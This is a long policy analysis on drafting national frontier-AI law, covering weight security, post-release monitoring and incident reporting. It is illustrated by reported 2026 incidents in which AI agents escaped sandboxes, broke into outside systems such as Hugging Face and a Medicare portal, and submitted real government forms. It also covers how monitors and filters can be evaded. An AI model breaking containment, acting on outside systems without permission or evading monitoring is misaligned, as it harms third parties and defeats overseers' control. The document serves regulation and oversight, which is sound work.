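The word "unreleased" is ambiguous because a company that sells access to a model through its website has released the model but not the weights. A national law can avoid this ambiguity by referring to weights that the developer has not published.

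A developer may also spread its security commitments over several documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, while its older *Preparedness Framework* also describes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If a law binds developers to their own rules, it should require them to list every document that contains a security commitment, so that they cannot put the stricter ones in a document that nobody can enforce.

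### Security levels

The Code suggests that developers compare their defences with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND. The report grades security by the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
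| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber services, in routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relate their own commitments to these levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight security in eleven company policies and capability thresholds in only nine, so a duty to protect weights should meet less resistance than most other duties.

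Choosing the level is harder. Level 3 looks like a low minimum for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, because a rival government could save most of that by spending $10 million on a theft. But RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 in 2024, and that getting there would take years of work with help from governments. A reasonable law would require level 3 for every covered model with unpublished weights, and level 4 once a model can give serious help with a weapon or a large cyberattack.

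The higher security level must be in place before the model has the dangerous ability, since a thief can copy the weights during training. A developer that rebuilds its data centres only after a bad test result will be months late. A national law can set the deadline for the stronger security using the forecasts that the Code already requires.

### Three ways to write the theft clause

The simplest clause uses a general standard:

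> The developer must protect the weights of a covered model with security adequate to the harm that their theft or alteration could cause.

A duty to maintain adequate security will rarely need updating, but a breach is hard to prove, as with any vague duty. The developer will hire experts to testify that its security was adequate, and the most persuasive evidence against them would be an actual theft, which the duty was meant to prevent.

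A drafter can instead name the attacker:

> The developer must secure the weights of a covered model so that ten experienced attackers with $1 million, six months and the best tools then on sale, or any one employee acting alone, would be unlikely to copy or alter them.

The required defences rise automatically as attackers' tools improve. To check them, the inspector relies on a test in which a hired team with the same resources as those attackers tries to reach a harmless file stored with the same protections as the weights. The security is too weak if the team reaches the file, but a failed attempt is only limited evidence that the security is adequate. If such attackers would succeed one time in five, three independent tests would all miss the weakness about half the time (0.8^3 = 51%). Testers can learn more by starting some attempts from inside, with an ordinary employee's account.

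The third form is a list of controls:

> The developer must encrypt the weights wherever it stores or sends them, keep a register of every copy, require two proofs of identity from anyone who opens them, and review the list of authorised people every six months.

An inspector can prove a breach of this clause in an afternoon by finding an unregistered copy or a missed review. But the clause will become outdated faster than the other two, because attackers will find routes that the list doesn't mention and the developer will have no duty to close them.

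The statute should name the attacker developers must defend against and let the regulator issue the list of controls as a minimum, with the Code's rule allowing equivalent substitutes. A missing control would then be a breach in itself. A successful test attack should trigger a deadline for repairs rather than an immediate fine, or developers will look for testers who are likely to fail. The penalty should apply if the developer misses the deadline or hides the result.

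### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

An incident in October 2026 shows how these clauses would work. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through weaknesses in other firms' business software. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that, according to Cathedral, the agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said the researchers had earlier spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements about time can be true if Cathedral counted only the route that worked.

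凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which draws on the Washington Post, gives a fuller account. Anthropic said that the researchers had not reached model weights, its AI systems' code or customers' conversations. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the importance of its findings for national security, breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

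Since nobody reached the weights, the incident would not by itself prove a breach of any of the three clauses. But some of the Slack messages discussed advanced models, and a thief can also learn from internal messages which employees have access to what. The duty should therefore cover every system that could give an attacker a route to the weights, including systems run by suppliers. The Code's list has no item for suppliers of ordinary business software, apart from keeping software up to date. Data protection law can continue to cover salary records.

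The incident also supports naming the attacker's tools in the clause. If AI agents can do in hours what used to take a skilled team weeks, a budget of $1 million buys a much more dangerous attack than it did when RAND wrote its report. To avoid a dispute like the one over the bounty rules, the developer and the testers should sign a list of the systems the testers may enter before an official test starts, and the testers should keep a complete log.

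### OpenAI's pause and the duty of containment

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and introducing new rules, as described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Under these rules, the company expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority monitoring alert was a false alarm.

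A month later, on 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet again and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert fell under the August rule, OpenAI missed its own limit by about two hours. Slow decisions may explain only part of the delay, because the company's kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

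OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, but outsiders could not easily tell why. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. OpenAI's later account dates the pause from 20 September and links it to the separate escape. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to the company alone.

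OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the containment rules that followed. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, frontier training now runs without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The output also stops if the central control breaks down.

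A national law should not copy the figure of 35 seconds, which depends on one company's equipment. It can require each developer to set its own figure and demonstrate it:

> Until a covered model has passed a written safety review, the developer must not give it access to systems outside a sealed environment, must regularly test that environment with the developer's most capable models, and must be able to stop the model within a time the developer has stated in advance and demonstrated in a drill.

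An inspector can order the developer to stop a harmless job as a drill and time how long it takes. For a real escape, the developer's records should show when monitoring detected it, when someone gave the order to stop and when the output ended. The inspector could then tell whether any delay came from a slow decision or a faulty shutdown mechanism.

The testing requirement matters because ordinary sandboxes have proved too weak. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack its new defences, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. A developer working from a list of standard controls could have recorded that it had a sandbox without discovering any of these weaknesses.

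The clause requires isolation only until the safety review, because isolation until public release would forbid much of a developer's normal work. OpenAI employees, for example, use unreleased models that have access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code. Because the developer conducts its own review, the law should at least require it to write down its reasons and keep them for inspection. This should not be controversial, since OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

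Containment is expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models did, and it described great cost and delay to its research. A company that accepts these costs and delays voluntarily is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, which is a good argument for putting the duty into law.

The problem extends beyond one developer. Zimmermann (2026), in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*, reported a similar failure at Anthropic in July. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system because a testing company had set up the test wrongly, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The duty must therefore also bind independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI,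 part II* goes further and asks governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. A developer gains from spreading responsibility this way, but the proposal is right to include hosts, because weights are often stored in data centres that the developer doesn't own.

### Checking security without helping attackers

A full description of a developer's defences would help a thief, so the public can't check this duty as it might check a published safety framework. An auditor can check it on the developer's premises, using the developer's equipment, and leave without copies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar pilot, in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work in a secure environment on site. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes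 and how long the assessors must wait before publishing. The pilot is voluntary and examines alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not protection against theft, but a regulator could use the same arrangements for a compulsory security audit.

The auditor's full report should stay on site. The public can have a summary with the security level the developer claims, whether it met that level, the auditor's name, the date, and how many serious findings the developer has failed to fix on time. None of this reveals where the weaknesses are. The number of overdue fixes is the most useful item, because a company can explain away a bad finding more easily than its failure to fix one for a year.

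A regulator can accept certification under a general standard such as ISO 27001 as evidence of routine controls and use the audit for attack tests. A certificate shows that a company manages information security systematically, but the company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and might leave out the computers that hold the weights. The certificate also doesn't show that the defences would stop a particular attacker.

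Laws on banks and critical infrastructure offer better templates. Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, many operators must keep a risk management programme and send the government a board-approved annual report on it. The Act also restricts the disclosure of sensitive information about their security. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires major financial firms to undergo realistic attack tests, normally every three years. Each firm gives its supervisor a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the problems, and receives an attestation that other authorities can accept.

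### Filing security details with many governments

Developers rightly object that each regulator with a copy of their security plans becomes another target. If thirty regulators held the same file and each had a 2% chance of a break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45% a year. The 2% is invented, but the risk may well be higher for a new regulator with a small IT budget.

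A national regulator should therefore collect the whole EU Model Report except the security part. For that part, it needs an attestation from an auditor it has accepted, the public summary, and a cryptographic hash of the full audit report. A hash is a short code that reveals nothing useful about a document but changes if anyone alters the document. If a theft occurs three years later, an inspector can demand the full report and use the hash to confirm that the developer has handed over the original.

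This arrangement leaves a small country dependent on somebody else's auditor, who may be under pressure from the developer's home government. The law should therefore give the country the right to read the full report at the developer's premises or in a secure room at an embassy, and to send an expert to observe the next attack test. Several countries could share one expert, as long as each keeps the right to reject the auditor's conclusion. If a developer refuses these terms, a wish to avoid extra copies cannot be its only reason.

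## Writing the duty to monitor models after release

Evaluators have a few weeks with a model before release, while customers may use it for years. A customer may connect it to a payroll system or a laboratory robot that no evaluator considered. Hobbyists share prompts and software that draw out abilities the testers had to work hard to find, and as computing gets cheaper, more people can afford the thousands of attempts a difficult task may need. Customers also run models in teams. One agent might map a network while another writes code and a third sends emails, and each could pass a test of its own part. The EU's Code of Practice lists collusion and other interactions between AI systems among the sources of risk, but evaluators can't test every team that customers will later build.

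### From a log to a decision

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log conversations and, for agents, each command and each connection to another system. Software, often a smaller AI model, scores the logs for signs of danger and flags the most worrying. A human reviewer then judges the user's purpose, for example whether someone asking about poisons is planning a poisoning, writing a thriller or teaching toxicology. Depending on the answer, the developer may close the case, warn the user, switch off a tool, or suspend the account and look for others that the same person controls. If the model did something that earlier tests suggested it couldn't, the evaluators have to test it again.

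A developer's logs record only part of what happens after a model is released. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts monitoring data into three kinds: where customers have built the model into products, how people use those products, and what harm results. A developer has plenty of usage data for its own chatbot but may have very little for another company's product built on the same model. Reports of harm often come from outsiders, such as hospitals or security researchers, so the developer also needs a channel for receiving them and someone to read them.

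Researchers can find weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the released model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The requirement does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A national law could adopt this requirement almost unchanged, though it should replace "adequate" with a minimum number.

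### The arithmetic of flagging

Suppose users have 10 million conversations with a model each day, and ten of them are dangerous. The developer's filter catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It will catch all ten dangerous conversations on about nine days out of ten. But it will also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one flag in a thousand will be real.

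If monitoring produces about 10,000 flags a day and each takes five minutes to review, the developer needs more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If it has staff to review only 9,000 a day, the backlog grows by about 1,000 a day. After three months, about 90,000 flags are waiting, and a new one waits ten days if reviewers take them in order. The developer could still truthfully tell a regulator that it monitors every conversation.

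Suspending every flagged account automatically would be worse, since it could cut off 10,000 innocent users a day, including biologists and security engineers whose ordinary work looks suspicious. A second filter is more useful. If it forwards 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms, reviewers receive about 210 cases a day, and nine people can spend 20 minutes on each. The developer then misses one more dangerous conversation every two days, or more if the same disguises fool both filters.

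A developer that is short of reviewers can also make the filter less sensitive, which shrinks the backlog but lets more dangerous conversations through. Reading random unflagged conversations would probably not reveal this. Even if the filter missed all ten dangerous conversations, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including one. A better test is to plant conversations that imitate dangerous ones and count how many the filter catches. Catching about 300 planted conversations without a miss would support the 99% figure, provided real attackers write in a similar way.

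A law that asks only whether monitoring exists will miss all of this. It should ask how many flags the developer can review and how quickly it acts on them:

> (1) The developer must monitor the use of a covered model for signs of the dangers listed in this Act. (2) The developer must state in its framework how long a flag at each severity level may wait for human review, and must employ enough reviewers to meet those limits. The regulator may shorten a limit. (3) Every three months, the developer must send the regulator the number of flags at each level, the share reviewed on time, the age of the oldest open flag, every change to the filter's sensitivity, and the results of tests with planted conversations.

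Response deadlines also need to cover the steps after review, because most of OpenAI's delay in stopping its escaped agent came after monitoring had detected it.

Subsection (2) sorts flags by severity because reviewing them in order of arrival would put a possible nerve-agent recipe behind thousands of trivial cases. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which uses the monitoring of medicines after approval as its model, also proposes escalating findings by severity rather than raw counts. That is right for single cases, but counts still matter because someone can split an attack into fifty dull questions across ten accounts, so that no single question would score highly. The paper also warns that averages over all users can hide a problem in one group. For a national regulator, that group may be people who write in the local language, so the quarterly figures should show them separately.

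### What the Code requires and what state laws omit

The Code requires developers to gather information after release about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. They must also monitor the model in any product they run themselves. The chapter lists eleven example methods, which developers must "take into account" but do not all have to be used. It sets no review capacity, response time or retention period for ordinary usage logs, so a developer with the backlog described above might still argue that its monitoring was "appropriate".

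The rules on updating the Model Report are more precise. An incident involving a similar model from another company can oblige a developer to update its report, which is sensible because models with similar abilities often share weaknesses. A change in how customers use the model can also require an update, even if the model has not changed. Each update needs a full new risk assessment, except for any parts of the previous one that are still valid, and a log of what changed and why.

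The deadline is looser when the developer did not plan the change. The developer must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and then has five business days from its own sign-off to give the AI Office access, so a slow sign-off postpones the deadline. The Code's extension of up to 15 business days for late reports also applies to updates. The six-monthly update is a partial safeguard, but a developer can skip it if it will release a more capable model within a month.

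*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the AI Act relies largely on reports made before a model goes on the market, and that later periodic reports may not let regulators monitor agents effectively. The Code is slightly stronger than this suggests, because an event can trigger an update at any time. But the developer decides whether such an event has occurred, and officials usually have no data to dispute that decision. The paper adds that better drafting alone won't solve the problem. Quarterly figures would help, but only if someone at the regulator notices unexplained changes, such as the number of flags falling by half.

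The American state laws contain no express duty to monitor use, keep usage logs or review flags. The legislative findings in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after release. But monitoring has to come first, because the duty to report starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that doesn't look will discover very little. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires that description to be "in detail", and Illinois adds an annual audit. A detailed promise to monitor would be binding in all three states, but a developer can avoid the obligation by promising less.

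Australia's drafters could repeat the omission. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists security controls during deployment and continuing disclosures about frameworks among the planned requirements. Neither clearly covers a customer who uses a secure model to plan an attack. According to Xinhua, the government has also agreed to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behavior". Companies can report such behavior reliably only if they monitor for it.

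### How long to keep logs

Keeping logs for longer helps investigators but puts users' privacy at greater risk. Australia's review of the health portal intrusion began months after the event, when a company that deleted all its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of it left to examine. But a year of stored conversations would include millions of people's medical worries and family quarrels, and would be valuable to thieves.

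Different records can have different periods:

| Record | Minimum period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary conversations | 30 days | Gives filters and reviewers time to work |
| Agents' commands and connections to outside systems | 1 year | Victims often discover break-ins late |
| Flagged conversations and reviewers' decisions | 2 years | Lets an inspector check the decisions and find patterns |
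| Records of serious incidents | 5 years | Matches the Code |

The first three periods are suggestions, and a country with strict privacy law may prefer shorter ones. Separating agents' actions from conversations matters most, because a list of commands usually reveals much less about a person's private life and more about how a break-in happened. The statute also needs to limit how long companies can keep ordinary conversations, or they will cite the safety law as a reason to keep them indefinitely. If an incident comes to light, the developer should have to suspend deletion of anything related to it.

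Privacy law may forbid a company from reading customers' messages without a legal basis, so the statute should provide one and limit it. Reviewers should see only flagged conversations, and should see the user's name only after they confirm a danger. The developer should not use records kept for this duty to train models or sell advertising. The regulator should normally receive statistics and a small sample of conversations with names removed, rather than direct access to the logs.

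The list of dangers must also be closed. A duty to watch for "harmful content" would let a future government order companies to look for its critics, using software and staff already in place. A duty limited to weapons, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control would be much harder to abuse. Officials could still stretch "manipulation" to cover ordinary campaigning, so the statute should expressly exclude lawful political speech.

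### What hosts must pass back

Business customers may object to monitoring because their conversations contain trade secrets or patients' records, and some will buy only a service that keeps no logs. The law can let providers delete these customers' conversations if the filter still checks each one as it happens and the system keeps those it flags. Without these conditions, an attacker could escape monitoring by registering a company.

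Monitoring is harder when a cloud host or another company runs the model on its own servers, because the developer may see nothing of how the model is used. The Code requires developers to tell such companies how to report incidents but does not require the companies to report anything. A national law can require the host to report incidents and require the developer to include the same duty in its contract with the host.

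The host should review flags itself and send the developer its findings, not its customers' text. Within a few days of confirming a case, it could send a description of the misuse, the model version, the tools involved and the safeguard that failed. Every quarter it could also report the number of flags and the share reviewed on time. If three hosts each see one failed attempt to get the same recipe, only the developer can notice the pattern. A small business that merely adds a chatbot to its website should only have to forward complaints.

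### Models used inside the developer

The Code defines monitoring as starting when a model goes on the market, which is too late for an agent that already has access to the company's source code. Developers must still assess risk throughout development, but the Code's examples of monitoring methods apply only after release. The three American states require summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has assessed nothing in a given quarter could argue that it has nothing to send.

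The law should apply the same duties of logging, review and response to internal agents. Privacy is less of an obstacle here, since most of the logs record the company's own work. But independence is harder to ensure, because the people who read the alerts may be colleagues of those whose project an alert would stop. Under one arrangement the Code accepts, a senior executive who does not also run research or product development is responsible for monitoring risk. That executive should be able to halt an internal agent without asking the project's manager.

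A distant regulator can probably get no more than quarterly figures on internal flags. These figures should include every case in which an agent tried to avoid monitoring, because any such case casts doubt on all the others.

### Once the weights are public

None of these steps works on copies that other people run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't observe how the model is used or trace misuse to its source. A fix helps only if the people running the copies choose to install it. Even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken the safeguards, so someone may create a dangerous version without meaning to. These admissions are more persuasive because the framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

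The developer can still do some monitoring. It can search download sites for altered versions of the model and test the popular ones. If it also sells access to the model, the misuse it sees there may indicate how people are misusing copies elsewhere. It can also build a watermark (a hidden pattern) into the model's output to help investigators trace it, but Tse and colleagues note that users can remove the watermark by retraining the model or editing its weights.

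They also point out that the largest open models need so much computing power that serious misuse is mostly limited to well-resourced groups. Many ordinary users will therefore go through a hosting service, where monitoring works. Regulators should worry most about criminal groups and governments that run the models on their own servers and so avoid that monitoring.

A statute should require these limited steps without treating them as equivalent to monitoring a hosted model. It should also specify when they end. Under the Code's definition, monitoring stops once the developer retires the model from the market, so a developer could take down its download page and stop monitoring while thousands of copies were still running. Three more years after retirement would be a reasonable minimum. Because developers can do so little after they release an open model, Tse and colleagues want them to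 set more cautious limits in their pre-release tests.

### Records and consequences

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) offers a ready-made list for the public part of the compliance record. Its seven monitoring indicators cover areas such as bug bounties, protection for outside researchers, procedures for reporting misuse, and coordination with governments. However, they measure only what a company discloses, and it could disclose excellent policies without anyone reviewing the flags its monitoring raises.

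The confidential part should therefore record, for each serious flag, when the filter raised it, when a person opened it, what that person decided and why, and when any action took effect. In the Australian case, the public dates do not establish whether OpenAI found the intrusion late or found it early and reported it late. A regulator would need the recorded times to know whether the company had breached its duty to monitor or its duty to report.

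The law should also say what each kind of finding obliges the developer to do:

| Finding | New evaluation | Restriction | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user misuses the model, and the safeguards worked as intended | No | Suspend the account | If it meets the definition of an incident |
| Users obtain a dangerous ability that the tests missed | Yes | Limit the ability until the evaluation ends | Yes, as an update to the Model Report |
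| A method of bypassing safeguards works for anyone who copies it | Yes, of the safeguards | Block it or limit access until a fix works | Yes, as an update |
| An agent acts on an outside system without permission | Yes | Stop the agent and similar ones | Yes, as an incident |
| Serious flags wait longer than the developer's own limit | No | Stop accepting new users for the riskiest features | In the quarterly figures |

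The last row gives a developer a commercial reason to hire reviewers before it expands. It may also tempt the developer to label serious flags as minor, so inspectors should re-score a sample of flags.

A developer could still argue for weeks about whether a finding belongs in the table. The developer's Model Report lists conditions that would undermine the case for release, and a national law can shorten the argument by giving that list legal force. Once one of those conditions occurs, the developer would have ten business days to complete a new assessment. If it missed that deadline, it would have to restrict the model until it finished the assessment.

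## Setting the rules for reporting incidents

Monitoring can show a developer what its models have done, but officials and victims often find out only if the developer tells them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government testers and voluntary company statements. California and the EU already had reporting duties in force, but their definitions were too narrow or too unclear to guarantee a report. A country that copies those definitions can expect to miss similar incidents.

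### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, and notified the EU's AI Office. It also published a technical report and let an outside group investigate, as Fischer and Presta recount in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

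OpenAI handled the earlier break-in at the Australian health portal much worse. The company had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute, then broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in Parliament in November to date the events.

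| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator know | 92 |

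Prime Minister Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI reported it by email on 9 September. Both are US dates, so the gap is 83 days in either country. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to report it.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the "initial timeliness and method of disclosure" by OpenAI inadequate, although the company had since been constructive. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protecting companies that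 disclose them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted both recommendations, but they commit it only to considering compulsory reporting and exploring ways to support disclosure.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It conceded, as Fischer and Presta noted, that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

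### What counts as an incident

California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Kodama and Chen summarise:

- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The other three kinds require actual harm. If an agent breaks into a government computer and harms nobody, its developer has to report the incident only if the agent also deceived the developer in this way. Nothing in the public account suggests that the Medicare agent did so, so California would almost certainly not have required a report.

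Fischer and Presta report that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and they found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it. The American deadlines therefore matter less than they appear to.

The EU's definition is broader but less clear. It covers death, serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes a few files might involve none of these. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting such breaches, but a developer that has not signed it can argue that the Act requires no report.

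Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), co-written by Hannes Bastians, argues that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article to support the claim that the definition arguably did not cover Hugging Face either. Both readings give drafters a reason not to make a reporting duty depend on harm, since two identical break-ins could then have different legal results because one agent happened to land on a more important machine.

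It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted. The Act's exclusion of research models and prototypes could apply to both of OpenAI's break-ins, because they happened during internal training or testing.

Companies can take advantage of such uncertainty. According to independent researchers, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May 2026 and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI had also not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised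 discussion forum. Euractiv's suggestion that the company might be reading the duty narrowly seems fair, although the Act's wording allows such a reading.

The Commission's later action has not settled the matter. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, described the action more modestly, saying that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is evidence that it wanted to know more, but not a ruling that either company had broken the reporting duty.

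A national law can avoid most of this dispute by defining an incident by what the model did:

> (1) A reportable incident is an event in which a developer's model, whether released or not, (a) contributes to a death, a serious injury or serious damage to property; (b) enters an outside computer system, or changes anything on it, without the permission of whoever runs it; (c) gets past the controls that separate it from outside systems; or (d) gives someone serious help with an attack described in this Act. (2) Copying or altering the unpublished weights of a covered model without the developer's permission is also a reportable incident. (3) Paragraph (1)(c) does not apply to a planned test of the controls in which the model reaches no outside system.

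Paragraph (1)(b) covers both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins without anyone having to argue about harm. It also covers a case described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). An Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. By August it had filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department said its systems were never compromised, so a definition that required a security breach would have missed the case.

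The paragraph also covers every customer who uses a model for petty hacking, so the regulator should be able to let developers report those cases as quarterly totals. Otherwise, the few reports about a model acting on its own would be hard to find among thousands about ordinary crime.

### Whether near misses count

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its definition of an incident, and GovAI wants reporting duties to cover them. Near misses are more common than disasters, so officials can learn from them sooner. An agent that gets past one barrier but not the next reveals the same weakness in the first barrier as an agent that reaches the internet.

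The main difficulty is the volume of reports. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while reviewing billions of agent runs. If a safeguard stopped an attempted escape in one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 near misses. An official who spent two hours on each would need more than a working year to read them all, and a small regulator would probably stop reading them.

It would help to require reports only of near misses in which a single remaining safeguard prevented a reportable incident. If a model breaks out of its sandbox but still faces two working barriers, the developer would record the event only internally. Developers can usually submit near-miss reports every quarter instead of immediately, grouped by cause, with a full account of the worst few. The regulator will then see if the same safeguard fails repeatedly, without having to read a separate form for each event.

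The law must also cover training, testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that reporting should be compulsory because frontier AI, like civilian nuclear power and aviation, poses extreme national security risks, but its proposed regime starts only after deployment. That was reasonable in early 2025, when most people worried about what customers would do with a model, but such a law would not have covered either of the 2026 break-ins.

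### What starts the clock

California requires developers to report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" (quoted in Kodama and Chen). A developer could argue that it has not discovered a *critical safety incident* until its lawyers decide that the event meets the definition, which might take weeks. The Code's deadline is better because it runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

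A national law should start the reporting period when anyone whose job involves security, testing or monitoring, even a contractor, has reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable incident. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. In such a case, the laboratory and the developer should each have to report the incident unless it knows the other already has.

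If the reporting deadline starts when a developer suspects an incident, some reports will be false alarms. After searching billions of old runs, a developer may have a hundred suspicious cases and not know which are real. It could report them all in one list, marked as unconfirmed, and withdraw the harmless ones later. The law should make withdrawal easy and free of penalty, or developers will wait until they are certain before reporting.

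A developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so the reporting deadline has to run from when it learns of the incident. Poor monitoring can still delay a report, but the law can require a developer that learns of an incident more than 30 days after it happened to explain in its report why its monitoring missed it. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to explain a gap of up to 54 days. The regulator could then treat a poor explanation as evidence that the developer had breached its duty to monitor.

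### How long the clock should run

CSIS found that New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while other rules set tiered deadlines based on severity. The table shows when notice of the Medicare break-in would have been due if OpenAI learned of it on 12 August. The security team may have known sooner, in which case every due date would be earlier.

| Rule | Deadline | Notice due | Does the definition cover the break-in? |
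|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| California, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 13 August | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | Almost certainly not |
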